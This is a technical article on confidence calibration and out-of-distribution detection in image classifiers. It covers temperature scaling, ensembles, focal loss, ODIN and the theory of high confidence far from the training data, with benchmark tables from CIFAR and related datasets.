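A network's calibration depends on the mix of images it is given. Suppose a DenseNet assigns 99 per cent confidence to 9,000 test images and gets 8,910 of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. If it then assigns the same confidence to 1,000 photographs of house numbers and gets them all wrong, accuracy at that level falls to 89.1 per cent, although the network hasn't changed. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10 images can't prevent this, because the fit doesn't use any photographs of house numbers.

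*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes altered images of familiar classes from images that belong to none of them. A blurred photograph of a cat still has a correct label, so researchers can measure accuracy and ECE as usual. A house number belongs to none of the network's ten classes, so every prediction is wrong. Confidence still can't fall below 10 per cent, because the ten softmax probabilities must sum to one, so the network can't be calibrated on such images. It can at most give them lower confidence than familiar ones, so that a user can reject them.

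### Degraded images of familiar things

The usual test for the first kind of change is CIFAR-10-C. It consists of CIFAR-10 test images with added distortions, such as random noise or blur (*Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, 2024). It follows the method that Hendrycks and Dietterich developed for ImageNet in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019).

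Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of distortion at five strengths, which gave 80 altered versions of the test set. They tested a 20-layer ResNet, not a DenseNet. The table shows how the ResNet's ECE varied across the 80 versions.

| Method | Lower quartile (%) | Median (%) | Upper quartile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
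| Dropout kept on after training | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| Average of ten networks | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |

Temperature scaling still helps, but it helps least where the network is most poorly calibrated. On a quarter of the altered test sets, the network had an ECE of about 18 per cent or more even after scaling.

The earlier ten-class example shows why. A temperature of 2.01 lowers the network's confidence to 94.09 per cent, which matches its accuracy on clean images. If blur cut accuracy to 70 per cent without changing the logits, the corrected network would be overconfident by about 24 percentage points. A real network's logits do change on blurred images, but evidently not enough to lower its confidence as far as its accuracy falls.

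Averaging ten networks trained from different random initial weights works better on the worst images. When the networks disagree about a blurred picture, their average probability is less extreme than any one network's. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't have this benefit, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement. Five networks gave most of the improvement, but they still require five times the computation of one.

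Focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently, also stays better calibrated than temperature scaling when images are strongly distorted. In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, Karandikar, Cain and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and measured a root-mean-square version of ECE. Focal loss scored 5.45 per cent on clean images, much worse than the 1.95 per cent of cross-entropy with temperature scaling, but it scored better on strongly distorted images.

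Part of this advantage may come from underconfidence. On CIFAR-100, the focal-loss network was underconfident on clean images. An underconfident network can lose some accuracy before it becomes overconfident. If the same holds on CIFAR-10, focal loss improves calibration on distorted images partly by giving up some calibration on clean ones.

### Confidence as a detector

The simplest way to detect images of things a DenseNet wasn't trained on is to use its confidence. A program accepts an image as familiar if the highest class probability is above a threshold, and rejects it otherwise. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this method in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

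Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar test images pass, then report the false-positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. Another measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

Both measures depend only on how the scores rank the images. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that the probability is misleading on its own, because it can be high for wrong predictions and unfamiliar images even when the ranking is useful. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives average confidences for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

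| Images | Average confidence (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9 | – |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Classrooms | 73.8 | 66.7 |
| Smoothed random noise | 82.5 | 81.8 |

The network was less confident on all four unfamiliar sets, but its confidence stayed far above the 10 per cent that would indicate complete uncertainty. It was more confident about smoothed noise than about photographs of classrooms.

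### How ODIN works

Liang and colleagues tested the baseline and ODIN on a DenseNet-BC-100 with k = 12. They trained it by the original recipe, and it misclassified 4.81 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images. ODIN leaves the trained network as it is and changes only how a program computes the score:

1. Run the image x through the network, divide the logits by a temperature T and take the largest softmax probability, S(x; T).
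2. Compute how S would change with each pixel value, and move every value a tiny step ε in the direction that raises S:

   x′ = x + ε sign(∇ log S(x; T))

3. Run the altered image through the network and accept it as familiar if S(x′; T) is above the threshold.

For most of the CIFAR-10 tests, the best settings were T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this ε is about a third of one level on the usual 0 to 255 scale, which is too small to see.

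The step separates the images because the score responds more strongly to changes in familiar ones. For small ε,

log S(x′; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε × (sum of the absolute derivatives of log S)

Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for unfamiliar images with the same score, so the step raises the CIFAR-10 images' scores more. A step that is too large makes detection worse because the approximation no longer holds.

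The table gives false-positive rates for DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet contains photographs of objects, while LSUN and iSUN contain scenes.

| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10: baseline (%) | CIFAR-10: ODIN (%) | CIFAR-100: baseline (%) | CIFAR-100: ODIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 | 67.8 | 17.3 |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.8 | 7.5 | 82.2 | 44.3 |
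| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.7 | 69.4 | 17.6 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6 | 3.8 | 83.3 | 44.0 |
| iSUN, shrunk | 37.2 | 6.3 | 84.8 | 49.5 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 57.1 | 47.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |

The last row is the hardest test and probably the most realistic, since CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of small photograph. ODIN still accepts almost half of the unfamiliar images when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, and four fifths when it was trained on CIFAR-100. In a related test, Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and treated the other 20 as unfamiliar. ODIN lowered the false-positive rate only from 84.1 to 81.1 per cent. The network's outputs for a red pepper, which belonged to an unfamiliar class, were much like its outputs for an apple, one of its training classes.

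They chose T and ε for each unfamiliar set using 1,000 images from that set. A user who doesn't know what images to expect can't do this, but the choice of tuning images mattered little. Settings chosen on random noise gave the same 4.3 and 7.5 per cent on TinyImageNet, and the worst combination of tuning set and test set gave 14.9 per cent.

ODIN also helped a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, but much less. On cropped TinyImageNet images, it cut the false-positive rate from 38.9 to 23.4 per cent. The DenseNet gained more, but this is weak evidence that dense connections are the reason, because the comparison covers only one trained network of each kind.

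The DenseNet is less accurate on the images that ODIN scores lowest. With a threshold that accepts 80 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, it correctly classified up to 98.5 per cent of the accepted images but only around 82 per cent of the rejected ones. A person should therefore check many of the images that a detector wrongly rejects as unfamiliar anyway, because the DenseNet is more likely to misclassify them.

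### Why ODIN needs such a high temperature

The best temperature for calibrating a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 was 2.4, while ODIN uses 1,000. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes this difference and explains that a very high temperature in effect turns the probability back into a comparison of logits.

At T = 1, confidence depends mostly on the gap between the two highest logits, so a familiar image can get lower confidence if it resembles a second class. For example, a DenseNet may give a photograph of a dog a high logit for "dog", a fairly high one for "cat" and low ones for everything else, because dogs look more like cats than like trucks. Liang and colleagues found that the lower logits tend to be closer together for unfamiliar images.

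Suppose a DenseNet outputs logits of 10 for "dog", 8 for "cat" and 0 for the other eight classes when shown a photo of a dog, and 5 for one class and 0 for the other nine when shown an unfamiliar image.

| Temperature | Confidence for the dog (%) | Confidence for the unfamiliar image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1 | 94.3 |
| 2 | 70.3 | 57.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.08 | 10.05 |

At T = 1 the unfamiliar image ranks higher, and at the other two temperatures the dog does. When T is large and there are K classes, the score is approximately

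S ≈ 1 / (K − G/T + H/(2T²))

where G is the sum of the gaps between the top logit and each of the others, and H is the sum of their squares. A larger G raises the score and a larger H lowers it. Familiar images tend to have a larger G, which helps detection, but also a larger H than unfamiliar images with the same G. As T grows, the H term fades faster, until the ranking depends on G alone. Above about T = 100, a further increase made little difference.

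Much of ODIN's improvement comes from temperature scaling. For cropped LSUN images, the best step size was zero, so temperature scaling alone cut the false-positive rate from 39.3 to 8.7 per cent.

Detection works as long as images like the training data consistently get higher confidence than unfamiliar ones, even if the difference is only 0.03 points. Calibration depends on the level of confidence itself, which at T = 1,000 would be about 10 per cent for images the DenseNet classifies correctly 95 per cent of the time. That is an ECE of about 85 per cent.

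### The calibration methods as detectors

A temperature chosen for calibration does little to help detect images unlike the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues tested two residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, scoring each image by the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities. The table gives AUROC for images of house numbers and for CIFAR-10 images with the strongest level of random noise. The focal-loss networks used the varying γ.

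| Network and loss | House numbers: before scaling (%) | After (%) | Noisy images: before scaling (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, cross-entropy | 61.71 | 59.66 | 77.53 | 75.16 |
| ResNet-110, focal loss | 90.83 | 90.97 | 85.05 | 84.70 |
| Wide ResNet, cross-entropy | 96.82 | 97.62 | 81.06 | 80.68 |
| Wide ResNet, focal loss | 98.29 | 98.20 | 87.05 | 87.30 |

Temperature scaling changed AUROC by less than 2.5 points in every case and lowered it more often than it raised it. Focal loss did better in all four comparisons, but its 29-point gain on house numbers with the ResNet-110 may be unreliable. The two networks trained with cross-entropy differ by 35 points on that test, so the ResNet-110's low cross-entropy score may reflect an unlucky training run. The gains of 6 to 8 points on noisy images are more consistent.

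### Far from the training data

Hein and colleagues prove that for a large family of networks, no temperature can remove high confidence everywhere. A network built from ReLUs, convolutions and pooling divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant:

z_k = v_k·x + a_k

If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k. The gap between the logit of the class with the largest v_k·x and each of the others then grows linearly with α, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 100 per cent. This holds for almost every x unless two classes have identical weights in that region, which is very unlikely in a trained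 network.

Dividing the logits by T only slows the growth, so the input must lie roughly T times as far out to reach the same confidence. The proof covers residual and skip connections. It should also cover a trained DenseNet, since joining feature maps is linear and batch normalisation uses fixed averages after training.

Pixel values in real images are bounded, so α can't grow without limit and the theorem doesn't apply directly. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the effect of scaling on their CIFAR-10 ResNet, using images of random noise. Multiplying the pixel values by 8.1 was typically enough to reach 99.9 per cent confidence. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range, the network still gave 99.9 per cent of them a confidence above 95 per cent.

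They then trained a network to have low confidence on noise, including the nearby variations that raised its confidence most. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 80.0 to 26.3 per cent, and the false-positive rate fell from 78.3 to 11.8 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. But average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the training data, stayed at 76.4 per cent.

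### Detection in 2025 and 2026

The 2016 baseline, which uses the network's maximum confidence as the score, is still competitive on CIFAR-10. *RankOOD* (2025) and *Mining the Shadows* (2026) report the same comparison figures for a network with 95.06 per cent accuracy. Maximum confidence has an AUROC of 90.73 per cent and a false-positive rate of 31.72 per cent. The largest logit gives 91.10 and 41.68 per cent, and a newer score called GEN gives 91.35 and 34.73 per cent. These two scores rank images slightly better overall than maximum confidence but accept more unfamiliar ones at the usual threshold. The rates aren't comparable with those of Liang and colleagues, who used other networks and images.

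Detectors do much worse on harder tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces a benchmark drawn from ImageNet's own validation images and tests 21 detectors on it. The lowest false-positive rate for any combination of detector and network is 64.4 per cent. For one recent vision model, the false-positive rate averages 21.2 per cent on other datasets but 65.0 per cent on this one.

Researchers still use DenseNet to study this question, often with CIFAR-100 as the training set. The DAVIS detector from Hassan et al. uses the maximum and spread of each feature map as well as the mean. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation* (2026) uses a DenseNet-121, a Wide ResNet and a vision transformer. On its DenseNet, the maximum-confidence baseline has a false-positive rate of 78.55 per cent, compared with 74.37 per cent for a score based on the sum of the exponentiated logits.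 Other researchers leave DenseNet out. For example, *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a ResNet-34 and a Wide ResNet for its CIFAR tests. With the ResNet-34, its method came second on CIFAR-10 to one that also trains on artificial unfamiliar images.
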